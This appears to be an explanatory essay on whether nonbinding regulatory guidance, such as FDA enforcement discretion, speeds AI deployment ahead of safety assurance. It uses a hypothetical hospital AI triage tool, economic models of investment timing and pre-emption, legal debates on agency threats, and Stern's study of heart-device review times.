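# Does nonbinding regulatory guidance speed AI deployment ahead of safety assurance?

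## What nonbinding guidance is and what it does not assess

Nonbinding regulatory guidance is advice that a public agency publishes about how it reads the law or plans to use its powers. A firm does not break the law merely by departing from this advice. Governments have issued much guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes as a first step towards binding rules and sometimes instead of them. One hope is that firms will bring useful products into use sooner if they understand the regulator's position. One worry is that they will do so before anyone has checked the products for safety, and that buyers will mistake the guidance for a safety check.

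A hypothetical hospital is considering buying an AI triage tool that reads the notes nurses take when patients arrive at the emergency department and ranks the waiting patients by urgency. The national regulator has just announced that it does not intend, for now, to review such tools before they go on sale, and the vendor brings a copy of the announcement to the sales meeting.

The hospital has learned from the announcement that the vendor may sell the tool without waiting for permission and that the regulator is unlikely to pursue the vendor for doing so. It has learned almost nothing about the tool itself, because nobody at the regulator has run it, seen its error rate or asked whether it ranks older patients with unusual chest pain too low. The same announcement would cover a rival product that put one in ten heart attack patients at the back of the queue.

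### Binding rules and guidance documents

US administrative law distinguishes fairly sharply between binding rules and advice. A binding rule is a statute or regulation whose breach can itself bring punishment. To make a regulation, a federal agency normally follows the "notice and comment" procedure in section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text). The agency publishes its proposal, lets anyone with an interest submit data and arguments, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. It must also respond to significant comments, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), and the final rule has the force of law.

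The same section exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from the procedure. In an interpretative rule, an agency explains what it takes a law to mean, and in a policy statement, it explains how it plans to use its discretion. Guidance is the umbrella term for both, according to the Yale law professor Parrillo (2018) in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, given to a committee of the House of Representatives. Agencies publish guidance documents, but these do not have the force of a rule.

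An agency can change such a statement as easily as it made it. In *Perez*, the Department of Labor had written in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not fall under a certain exemption from the overtime-pay rules. In 2006, after new regulations, it wrote that they did. In 2010 it withdrew that letter and returned to its earlier view. It did not seek public comment on any of these statements, and the Court held that it did not have to. If the triage tool's regulator worked under the same law, it could reverse itself in the same way.

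The regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, state that guidance binds neither the public nor the agency (*Good guidance practices*, 2019). A firm may take another approach if it still complies with the law. FDA staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, and they may not write "must" or "shall" in it except to describe a duty that a statute or regulation already imposes. Binding rules differ from guidance in having legal force. Public consultation alone does not distinguish them, because the FDA usually invites comments on drafts of its more important guidance. In the interviews behind *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo found that firms often feel strong pressure to follow guidance even though it is not binding.

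Guidance is a form of soft law, as are codes and voluntary standards. Soft law sets expectations, but nobody can enforce it in court as it stands. This definition follows Marchant, who expected in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that soft law would fill most of the gap while traditional regulation of AI remained piecemeal. Other jurisdictions have comparable instruments.

- In the EU, an expert group wrote voluntary ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and lawmakers later built many of the same principles into the binding AI Act, as Pasqua recounts in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*.
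- In the UK, the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) publishes guidance alongside binding device regulations, and its officials were still discussing a framework suited to generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
- Japan's government published AI guidelines in December 2025 that create no legal duties and carry no penalties, as the law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026).

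### When an agency chooses not to enforce

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a product before the maker may sell it. Enforcement discretion is an agency's announcement that it does not intend to enforce a legal requirement. When an agency applies enforcement discretion to premarket review, the maker can sell the product without review, although the law still requires it.

FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) sorts health software into three groups. The first does not meet the legal definition of a medical device, so device law does not apply to it. The second meets the definition and could endanger a patient if it malfunctioned, and FDA concentrates its oversight on this group. The third also meets the definition, but FDA regards it as lower risk and does not intend "at this time" to enforce the requirements for it.

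A maker in that middle group can start selling in the US immediately, without advance approval, according to *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), an explainer for inventors from the National Institutes of Health. FDA can still enforce later if risks emerge that it did not foresee, and other authorities, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the office that enforces health-privacy rules, may have their own requirements. An agency's silence also doesn't protect anyone from private lawsuits, as Dowd points out in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a summary of the leading case on the subject. The hospital therefore knows what one regulator currently plans to do, but not whether the tool is lawful in every respect or whether a harmed patient could sue.

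The leading case also shows that a decision not to enforce may have little to do with whether a product works. Prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas asked FDA to stop the states from using certain drugs for lethal injection. They alleged that nobody had tested the drugs for that purpose and that untrained staff would probably administer them. FDA refused. Its commissioner thought the agency's authority was unclear and added that in this area it generally acted only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. He made no finding that the drugs killed quickly or painlessly. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, because an agency has to weigh whether it would win, whether the case fits its priorities and whether it has the staff and money to act. An outsider who knows only that a regulator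 did not act cannot tell which of these reasons explains the decision.

*Chaney* concerned a single refusal to enforce, so it is less certain that courts would decline to review an announcement covering a whole class of products. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had in effect abandoned its duties. Parrillo adds that the federal appeals court in Washington will strike down industry-friendly guidance if the agency applies it too rigidly. He doubts that this helps the people the law protects, since hardly any of them take part in individual proceedings to ask for stricter treatment. The hospital's patients would be among those unlikely to ask.

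The hospital learned almost nothing about the tool itself, but it did learn how FDA judges the class of software the tool belongs to. FDA explains on its public list of such software that it holds back because these functions "pose lower risk to the public". A buyer may give that safety judgement some weight, but it applies to the whole class and rests largely on what would happen if the software went wrong. FDA's 2022 policy directs oversight to functions that could put a patient at risk if they did not work as intended. FDA does not examine individual products when it draws up the list, so the list doesn't show how often a particular product goes wrong. One program in the class may fail once in a thousand uses and another once in ten. The class judgement can also become outdated, and in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) FDA ties decisions of this kind to its "current understanding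 of the risks".

### Legal clarity and safety knowledge

Legal clarity means knowing whether one may sell or use a product. Its opposite, regulatory uncertainty, is doubt about which rules apply to the product, what they require or how the authorities will enforce them. Safety knowledge means knowing whether the product works without unacceptable harm. An agency can provide legal clarity by publishing a page of text, but safety knowledge requires somebody to examine the product.

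Safety assurance means evidence, checked by someone able to reject it, that a particular product is acceptably safe for a particular use. A vendor's own accuracy figures do not meet this definition on their own, because the vendor is unlikely to reject them. Nor does a finding that triage software as a class is low risk, because it is not about a particular product. A sound trial in adults does not provide assurance for children, because it did not examine the tool's use on them.

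A hospital can check a tool's safety itself. Suppose the hospital ran the tool silently for three months beside its own nurses, compared both rankings with what later happened to the patients, and was willing not to buy the tool. If the trial were large enough to catch the rare, serious misses, the hospital would have safety assurance for its own use without any government review. A tool may therefore have safety assurance even when guidance removes a review, but someone other than the regulator has to supply it, and a small clinic may have nobody with the data or the time.

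Knowing a tool's legal status is different from knowing whether it is safe. A tool may have several good trials behind it while its maker still cannot tell whether it counts as a medical device. The exempted triage tool's legal position is fairly clear, but its safety is unknown. Premarket review obscures this difference because it settles both questions in one decision. Buyers who have spent years purchasing reviewed devices therefore have good reason to treat permission to sell as a sign that someone has examined the evidence. That inference misleads them when an agency lifts the review and still permits the sale.

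### Evidence, exemption and practice guidance

The conclusions a reader can draw from guidance depend on its purpose. Evidence guidance describes what developers must show to pass a review that still takes place. For example, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends which documents a maker should send FDA so that the agency can evaluate the software's safety and effectiveness. Exemption guidance, such as the triage announcement, states that a class of products needs no review or that the agency will not enforce the review requirement. Practice guidance recommends good conduct where no product review exists. Pasqua's examples include Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption (October 2025), which recommends six practices, and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework.

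| Kind of guidance | What a firm learns | Does anyone examine a product? | What a reader may infer about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What to submit for review | Yes, the regulator, once the firm applies | Nothing from the guidance; the decision on the individual product is what counts |
| Exemption | That it can sell without review, at least for now | Not the regulator before sale | At most, that the agency thinks the class lower risk |
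| Practice | What conduct the agency recommends | Only if the firm, a buyer or an outside tester arranges it | Nothing about a product; a firm that follows the advice may be more careful, but someone has to verify that |

A single document can contain more than one kind of guidance. FDA's 2022 software policy lists some functions for which FDA does not intend to enforce requirements and others on which it focuses its oversight. A vendor who says a product "falls under FDA guidance" could mean either list, so a buyer should ask which one applies.

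### Speed, displacement and approval signal

Whether guidance speeds AI deployment ahead of safety assurance is several questions, which need different evidence and can have different answers. For example, guidance might bring a tool into hospitals sooner without weakening any rule or misleading anybody, and patients would benefit if the tool works.

Business groups argue that the regulatory framework affects how soon firms adopt a technology. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This is a lobbying group's prediction, addressed to an agency that plans more AI guidance in the coming year, as Taylor reported in *FDA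 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). To test whether guidance makes firms adopt a technology sooner than they otherwise would, a researcher needs the dates on which similar firms or hospitals began using similar tools, some with guidance and some without.

Comparing AI use before and after guidance is issued cannot show whether the guidance increased it, because use might have risen anyway. Parrillo's interviewees described agencies issuing guidance because firms kept asking for it, and firms ask when they are already interested in a technology. An experiment that assigns guidance at random avoids this problem, and comparing nearly identical products on either side of a cut-off in the guidance might too. The study also has to measure adoption, meaning actual use by firms or the public. Approvals, funding and product launches are easier to count but do not establish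 use, since a hospital can buy a cleared device and never use it.

**Displacement** occurs when a binding safety requirement disappears, arrives late or comes out weaker because a nonbinding measure exists. This cause is hard to establish, since an agency that issues no guidance does not necessarily write a rule instead. Parrillo warns that it may set out no policy at all and decide case by case, and he quotes a drug company executive who preferred guidance to waiting "twenty years" for a rule. The EU's voluntary guidelines came before its AI Act, but that order does not show whether the Act would have come sooner, later or never without them. Better evidence would be agency records in which officials drop or soften a planned rule and give the guidance as their reason, or experiments in which people decide on a binding measure with and without a voluntary one available. Enforcement discretion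 is harder to classify because the announcement itself suspends a requirement. How much protection the public loses then depends on whether the agency was enforcing the requirement before.

An approval signal is anything in or around a document that leads readers to think a regulator has found a product safe. Identifying one requires evidence from readers. A researcher could show hospital buyers the same product page with and without a mention of the guidance, and ask whether a government agency has tested the product. Sales material and purchasing files would show whether the same confusion occurs outside an experiment. FDA's regulation on guidance requires every document to include, among other things, its date, the office that issued it and a prominent notice that it is not binding. It does not require a statement of whether FDA has examined any product, so a hospital manager could understand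 the notice and still think the agency had tested the software.

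## Why clarity could speed adoption and weaken safety demands: the theory

A hospital that wants an AI triage tool may still put off buying it, because it would lose its money if the tool became illegal next year. Economists' standard account of this hesitation gives the best reason to expect guidance to speed adoption. Guidance could also weaken the demand for safety, either because buyers read too much into it or because people stop campaigning for a binding rule.

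### Waiting for legal certainty

Economists call an investment irreversible if the buyer cannot recover the money. Much of a hospital's spending on a triage tool is irreversible, including the cost of connecting it to patient records and training the nurses. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated the chance to make such an investment as an option, which a firm uses up when it invests and keeps while it waits to learn more. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel had already pointed out, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), that the usual rule, to invest whenever benefits exceed costs, ignores the value of this option.

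Suppose the triage tool costs 100. Over its life, it is worth 180 to the hospital if it stays legal and nothing if it does not. The hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool will stay legal and expects the regulator to decide within a year.

- If the hospital buys now, it gains 0.6 × 180 − 100 = 8 on average.
- If it waits, it buys only if the tool turns out to be legal, and then gains 80. That is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year from now, or 43.6 today at a discount rate of 10%.

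Buying now is profitable, but waiting is worth more than five times as much, so the hospital waits. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring would cost it more than the information it expects is worth. Here deferring costs less than 1, since a gain of 8 next year is worth 7.3 today. The information is worth 36.4, because in four cases out of ten it keeps the hospital from losing 100.

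If the regulator publishes guidance that makes legality certain, buying now is worth 80 and waiting is worth 72.7, so the hospital buys. With these numbers, it buys only if its confidence in legality exceeds about 93%. If guidance raised that confidence from 60% to 85%, the hospital would still wait.

That is a demanding threshold for a document that an agency can withdraw as easily as it issued it. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of learning under the EU's AI Act, goes further and argues that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that some uncertainty is useful because it makes developers and regulators work out together what abstract requirements mean in practice.

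The hospital's calculation leaves out harm to patients, because the 180 is only the tool's value to the hospital. If the tool also did 90 worth of harm to patients and the hospital never had to pay for it, the hospital would gain 80 but there would be a net loss of 10 overall. Guidance that sped up the purchase would then make that loss happen sooner.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this gap formally. An AI firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back, and it weighs harms less, or benefits more, than society does. People learn about the technology's dangers both by using it more widely and by letting time pass, so society has a reason to wait even if the firm's lawyers are satisfied. The policy that performs best in the worst case is a cap on how fast the firm may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Such a cap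 is binding, and a firm that knows the limit also knows what it may do.

### Adding a safety test

A safety requirement does not necessarily undo the effect of clarity. If the law is clear and requires a test that costs 15, which the tool passes, buying now is worth 180 − 100 − 15 = 65 and waiting is worth 59.1, so the hospital still buys now.

Going ahead now is still worth more than waiting if the tool might fail its test. If the tool has a 90% chance of passing and the test comes before the purchase, going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 80 − 15 = 57, compared with 51.8 for starting next year. The time a test takes matters more than its price, because a year-long test keeps the hospital from using the tool for that year, however clear the law is.

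The case for clarity is therefore compatible with regulation and does not specifically favor guidance. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) conclude from a review of research that the evidence on regulation itself is mixed, while uncertainty discourages investment more consistently. They recommend stable national laws and predictable enforcement, and note that regulation can also build consumers' trust. They suspect that President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws could hold back innovation because it leaves firms unsure which laws will survive. By this reasoning, a binding rule that an agency is unlikely to change should speed adoption more than a policy that holds only "at this time".

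### When clarity would not change the decision

The hospital in the example waits because it expects an answer from the regulator. If it expected the regulator to stay silent indefinitely, it would compare 8 now with 7.3 next year, and buy now. An agency that promises guidance for next year may therefore delay purchases that would have gone ahead if it had said nothing.

Guidance also affects when the hospital buys the tool more than whether it does. If the tool is in fact legal, the hospital buys it this year with guidance or next year without. A researcher who compared adoption with and without guidance would find a large effect after one year but might find none after five.

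A refund guarantee also makes buying now more attractive. If the vendor agreed to return the full price after a year if the tool had become illegal, buying now would be worth 44.4, slightly more than waiting. Renting software by the month is closer to this case than buying software that a hospital has to build into its records system, so legal doubt should delay the adoption of rented software less.

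*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why organisations never build certain AI systems or later abandon them. The legal reasons it lists include missing guidance, unclear rules, the cost of complying with clear rules, and the fear of lawsuits. An agency's statement about its own plans does little to reduce compliance costs or the fear of lawsuits.

AI also improves quickly, which gives buyers a reason to wait even if the law is settled. In the earlier case where legality is certain, buying now is worth 80. If a tool only 5% more valuable will be on sale next year at the same price, waiting is worth 80.9, so the hospital waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy a system, wait, or run a pilot. Faster expected progress can make full deployment less attractive relative to waiting, even though it makes AI more valuable overall. This effect is weaker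 when the installed system can absorb more of the later improvement. A hospital that can cheaply swap in next year's model has little reason to wait, while one that would have to build its workflow around this year's model has much more.

In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than just waiting exactly when the skills the organisation gains from it are worth more than it costs. The silent three-month trial beside the hospital's own nurses would be such a pilot, and it would also produce safety knowledge. Some of the delay that uncertainty causes may therefore be useful, because a hospital unsure about the law or next year's products has a reason to run a trial that a hospital in a hurry to buy might skip.

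### Mistaken inference

In the waiting model, the hospital correctly reads the guidance as information about the law. If the hospital instead reads it as information about the tool, the guidance can speed the purchase for a worse reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of this effect.

A buyer initially thinks a tool has a 0.70 probability of being safe. The vendor then shows the buyer guidance that an agency wrote without anyone examining a product. The agency would have issued the same guidance whether or not the tool was safe, so the buyer's probability should stay at 0.70.

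Suppose the buyer instead mistakes the guidance for a screening test that passes 95% of safe tools and 30% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such tools, 700 are safe and 300 are not, so the test would pass 665 safe tools and 90 unsafe ones, or 755 in all. The buyer concludes that the tool is safe with probability 665/755, or 0.88, and so expects about 12 unsafe tools in every hundred when there are really 30.

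The error can lead a hospital to skip a trial it would otherwise run. Suppose an unsafe tool would cost the hospital 100, and the hospital could run a trial that costs 15 and catches every unsafe tool. At the correct probability, the trial saves 0.30 × 100 = 30 on average, which is more than it costs, so it is worth running. At the mistaken probability, it appears to save only 11.9, so the hospital skips it, even though no safety rule has changed and every sentence in the official document is accurate.

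Even careful buyers can make this mistake. Suppose the regulator used to review triage tools with a screen of this quality. Buyers saw only the 755 tools that passed, and they learned from experience that about 88% of them were safe. When the regulator stops reviewing, all 1,000 tools reach the market and the safe share falls to 70%. A buyer who relies on past experience now overestimates that share by about 18 percentage points.

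A small upward revision can still be reasonable if the agency has judged the whole class lower risk. Surveys and experiments would have to measure how often real buyers revise by more than this, because Bayes' rule gives only the consequences of a mistake once a buyer has made it.

### Pre-emption

The remaining mechanism is political. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, started from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. Consumers will organise and press their case only if the law is worth the expense. Firms can therefore head off a law by voluntarily improving just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile.

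Suppose a binding safety rule is worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it costs 6. The public would gain 4 on balance, so it campaigns. If firms first adopt a voluntary measure worth 4.1, the rule would add only 5.9, which is less than the campaign costs. The public then doesn't campaign, and it gets safety worth 4.1 instead of 10.

The public is still slightly better off, with 4.1 and no campaign to pay for, compared with a net 4 after campaigning. The same holds for other numbers, because a measure stops the campaign only if it is worth more to the public than what campaigning would leave it. If the measure also costs the firms less than the rule would, everybody gains. Maxwell and colleagues set out the conditions under which voluntary action leaves nobody worse off, after accounting for the cost of influencing policy.

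The comforting half of the conclusion rests on several assumptions.

- **The public judges the measure correctly.** If people think a voluntary code is worth 4.1 and it is really worth 1, they give up a net gain of 4 for a gain of 1. A document that readers mistake for a safety approval could produce this error, so mistaken inference makes pre-emption more harmful.
- **The measure lasts.** Firms may let it lapse once the campaigners have gone home. The public would then have to start again and pay the 6 after all.
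- **The people who would campaign are the people at risk.** Suppose the rule is worth 10 to an organised group and another 10 to patients who have no part in the campaign, and the voluntary measure is worth 4.1 to each. The organised group comes out slightly ahead. The patients lose 5.9 and save nothing, because they were never going to pay for the campaign.
- **The threat is real.** If the campaign had only a 50% chance of success, the rule would be worth 5 in expectation and nobody would spend 6 on it. The firms could then offer nothing.

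The patients' case seems the likeliest to fail for medical AI, since few emergency patients belong to any group that follows device regulation.

The threat of regulation has the best evidence of these points. Maxwell and colleagues looked at releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. As the threat grew, firms reduced their releases. This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves when they fear a rule, though it does not show that their restraint prevented one. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a related result in a model that unfolds over time and adds boycotts. With a regulator present, the firm restrains itself to forestall public rules, and activists keep up boycotts to make such rules likelier. Other researchers have tested the pre-emption idea directly in experiments with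 voters, activists and officials, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*

Both models describe firms that restrain themselves, so applying them to an agency's guidance takes an extra step. Practice guidance fits the models reasonably well if firms follow it and campaigners count that as progress. Exemption guidance fits badly because an announcement that an agency will not review triage tools gives the public no improvement worth 4.1. It could end a campaign only by discouraging or misleading the campaigners.

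The example also assumes that the binding rule would make people safer, which depends on how lawmakers design it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a use such as triage. Putting simple numbers into the model's formulas shows how a weak rule can backfire. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the safety it adds itself. Without any rule, each adds half a unit, so the product's safety level is 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

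Now a rule requires the second company alone to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. The first company can add nothing and rely on the second to meet the standard. The first then earns 0.9 instead of 0.75, while the second still makes 0.09 and stays in business. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. In the full model, suitable standards for both companies remove the problem and can leave both better off. A voluntary measure might have prevented a campaign for a bad rule, so the loss from pre-emption depends on which rule the public would have won.

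### Informal pressure and the rule of law

Legal scholars have argued about much the same trade-off without formal models. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended agencies that use warnings instead of rules while an industry is changing fast. These warnings include speeches, letters and private meetings with firms. Wu argued that an agency facing a new technology otherwise has two poor choices. It can write a rule based on facts it barely understands, which will probably last for years, or it can stay out and let industry practices settle without any public influence. A warning gives the agency some influence and commits it to less than a rule would. Wu thought the argument was much weaker for settled industries, where regulators know enough to write rules.

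Wu's defence covers only guidance that gives at least some warning that the agency might act, and it excludes "mere policy guidelines". Exemption guidance is nearly the opposite, since the agency announces that it does not plan to act. Practice guidance may or may not carry a warning. Adam Thierer pointed to a clear example of a warning in *DOT's Driverless Cars Guidance* (2016). The US Department of Transportation described its advice on automated vehicles as "not mandatory" but added that it might later propose to make parts of it binding. In the pre-emption model, such a hint maintains the threat of binding rules and so gives firms a reason to offer something.

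The hint also gives hospitals a reason to wait. In the waiting model, if a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that next year's rule will make its new tool useless, buying now is worth 62 and waiting is worth 65.5. Soft pressure can therefore slow adoption, although people usually expect nonbinding guidance to speed it up.

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) replied to Wu that relying on threats leads to persistently weak oversight. Once an agency and its industry get used to informal signals, it may take a tragedy to restart the discussion. Cortez's main example is FDA's early policy on medical software, which became outdated during a revolution in computing. Cortez preferred the approach of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which began with informal principles for internet providers and later turned them into binding rules. Cortez concluded that agencies should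 use threats only as a short step towards binding action. An agency worried about acting too early can experiment with the timing or enforcement of its rules.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objected to the threats themselves, even short-lived ones. Cortez counts the FCC's history as a successful transition to binding rules, but Brito saw it as several years of pressure with no legal basis. In a 2004 speech, the FCC's chairman set out four "Internet Freedoms" that the industry should respect. The next year the agency investigated a small telephone company, Madison River, for allegedly blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to end the investigation without admitting wrongdoing. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC lacked the authority it had relied on in a similar case against Comcast.

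Brito also disagreed with Wu that the choice is between a premature rule and silence. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start writing a rule and stop if the facts do not support it. Regulators who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to make a good threat. Wu had answered that mistaken threats do little harm because firms may ignore them. Brito seems right to reply that a threat is useful only if it changes what firms do, and that such a threat can do damage.

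Brito's main case is Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy for adults. After children swallowed magnets and needed surgery, the Consumer Product Safety Commission wrote to the makers in July 2012, demanding that they stop selling them. Eleven makers and importers agreed. Two refused at first, including Maxfield & Oberton, which sold Buckyballs. Commission staff then contacted its largest retailers, several of which stopped selling the magnets, and the company closed that December. No judge or agency tribunal had yet found the product unlawful, although the commission had filed a complaint and proposed a rule in September.

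Brito tells the story largely from the company's side and plays down the injuries, but the case still shows that informal pressure can take a product off the market before anyone has settled whether it is too dangerous. Exemption guidance can likewise let a product onto the market before anyone has settled whether it is safe enough. Both decisions can be made without a procedure in which someone tests the evidence.

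All three scholars assume that a new technology calls for some early response from regulators, or at least an inquiry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the wider belief that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking, and describes the call for new statutes and agencies as a reflex that goes back to the printing press. Thierer, who generally wants innovators to proceed without permission, shared Brito's worry about arbitrary power but thought informal guidance was probably still better than the rigid systems it was replacing.

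### Predictions

If legal doubt holds buyers back, those who had serious doubts and would lose the most money if the law went against them should adopt soonest after guidance appears. Hospitals that rent software by the month have less to lose, so they should respond less. Purchases should dip when an agency announces that guidance is coming and recover once it is published. Guidance that confirms a demanding but quick test should also speed adoption. This prediction is the most useful for policy because it separates the effect of clarity from the effect of lighter requirements.

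Guidance could raise adoption by removing legal doubt or by leading buyers to infer wrongly that a product is safe, and sales figures alone cannot separate the two. If buyers are making that mistake, those who have seen the guidance should rate a product as safer even though nobody examined it, and they should run fewer trials of their own. A plain statement that the agency tested nothing should remove most of that effect, but it should make little difference to buyers who were only waiting for legal certainty.

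If voluntary measures pre-empt binding rules, the effects should be visible outside the market. After a voluntary measure appears, there should be fewer petitions and bills for a binding rule, and less public support for one. The theory also predicts that firms will offer such measures when a rule looks likely and let them weaken when it no longer does. If firms adopt equally strong measures where no rule is likely, they probably have some other motive, such as winning customers or avoiding lawsuits.

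## Economic studies of guidance, approval times and product safety

If clarity alone speeds up technology, the effect should appear where a regulator keeps a demanding review and only explains what evidence it wants. The FDA did roughly that for several kinds of heart device between 2008 and 2010. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, measured what happened to their review times, which is the closest thing to a direct test of evidence guidance. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, had already described the data and tests at length.

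### First and later entrants

FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Stern studied Class III, the highest-risk class, which includes pacemakers, artificial heart valves and silicone breast implants. Their makers must give FDA clinical evidence and wait for approval. The data cover 847 devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. These devices fall into 249 product codes, which are FDA's labels for devices of the same design and purpose.

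In a parallel sample of 693 drugs, reviews were about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry. For devices, Stern found the reverse, with longer reviews for earlier entrants, but almost all of the pattern came from the first device in each code. When Stern left those first devices out, order of entry made no detectable difference to review length.

The cleanest comparison is between the first device in a product code and the next one whose maker applied after FDA had approved the first. Stern found that the pioneer's review took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer after controlling for medical specialty, year, priority status and the maker's experience with FDA. That delay is large compared with the 3.8 years for which the average pioneer had the market to itself. Stern estimated that it costs the maker at least 7% of what it spends on bringing the device to market. Small private firms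 made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers, which is consistent with their being least able to afford the delay, but the sample was small and the difference was at best marginally significant.

### Unfamiliar technology or an unclear application

The first device of its kind might take longer to approve because FDA has to work out how an unfamiliar technology behaves in the body. Or FDA may understand the technology well enough, but neither it nor the maker knows what a convincing application should contain. Guidance can settle what goes into an application, but it does much less to help reviewers understand a new technology.

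Uncertainty about what evidence an application needs is a bigger problem for devices than for drugs. Most new drugs go through three standard phases of trials. Device law allows many kinds of study, and a good trial of a breast implant doesn't show how to test a pacemaker. Stern recounts the case of Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device for shrinking enlarged hearts. In 2002 the company believed it was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

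To separate the two explanations, Stern looked at devices that were the first in a new product code but used technology FDA already knew. FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later models their own codes because their design had changed, for example to place two electrodes in the heart.

Stern sorted about 180 heart devices into eight technologies, such as stents, valves and defibrillators, to test whether the delay was associated with being first in a technology or first in a code. The first devices in a code took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, even after Stern controlled for whether the technology was new. Being first in a technology added no detectable further delay.

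The 2014 figures are too imprecise to support Stern's conclusion that approval times are "largely unrelated" to novelty. They include only eight technologies, and so at most eight devices that were the first to use one. The estimated effect of a new technology ranges from a review one year shorter to one ten months longer. The test does show that a new code is associated with delay even when FDA knows the technology, but it does not show why. A device that needs its own code may also need evidence that earlier models did not.

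### Review times after guidance

More direct evidence comes from four documents Stern found, in which FDA explained how it would evaluate particular Class III heart devices. FDA published each one after it had approved several products of that kind. For drug-eluting stents (small mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug), makers had applied for five products and FDA had approved four before the guidance came out.

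| Device | Guidance published | Average review before guidance (months) | Average review after guidance (months) | Applications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |

Reviews became shorter in all four groups. They might have done so without guidance, so Stern matched each application with two others for heart devices that never had guidance and were similar in order of entry, year, number of applications and usual review time. In this comparison, guidance was associated with reviews 6.1 months shorter, a fall of about 40%. This is the most cautious of Stern's estimates. The same method gives 8.5 months for the devices that actually had guidance, and a before-and-after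 comparison with statistical controls gives about 10 months.

All of these estimates rest on few cases. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes the result as covering nine devices, as Stern does in places, but these are nine product codes, and only four guidance documents covered them. Only 15 applications came after the guidance, compared with 49 before.

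FDA also chose when to publish guidance. Stern acknowledges that the agency may favor popular devices. It may also wait until its reviewers have learned how to evaluate a device, in which case their experience would have shortened later reviews even without guidance. Matching on the order of entry helps with this, but FDA can understand one device much better than another that had the same place in that order.

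Missing data on slow applications may also make the guidance look more effective than it was. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because, among more recent applications, only the quickest approvals would have appeared in the records. Every application that followed guidance dates from 2008 or later, so some slow ones may still have been waiting at FDA when Stern collected the data. Comparing applications from similar years reduces this bias.

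A shorter review doesn't necessarily get a product to patients sooner either, because review time is measured only from when the maker applies. If guidance leads makers to run a durability test before they apply, when FDA would otherwise have asked for it halfway through the review, the review becomes shorter but the total wait may stay the same. Guidance would save more time where it kept a company from running the wrong trial, as Acorn may have done.

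Stern had no data on how many hospitals used the devices or how many patients they harmed, and said the study took no position on how to balance speed and safety. The records also contain only approved products, so they cannot show whether guidance changed which products FDA approved. But FDA still examined every device, and it can review a better-prepared application faster without being less thorough. In the case of the hospital's triage tool, FDA would similarly specify in a document which trial it wanted from the vendor, then judge the results. Stern's finding is not evidence that waiving the review would be equally harmless.

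### Waiting for promised guidance

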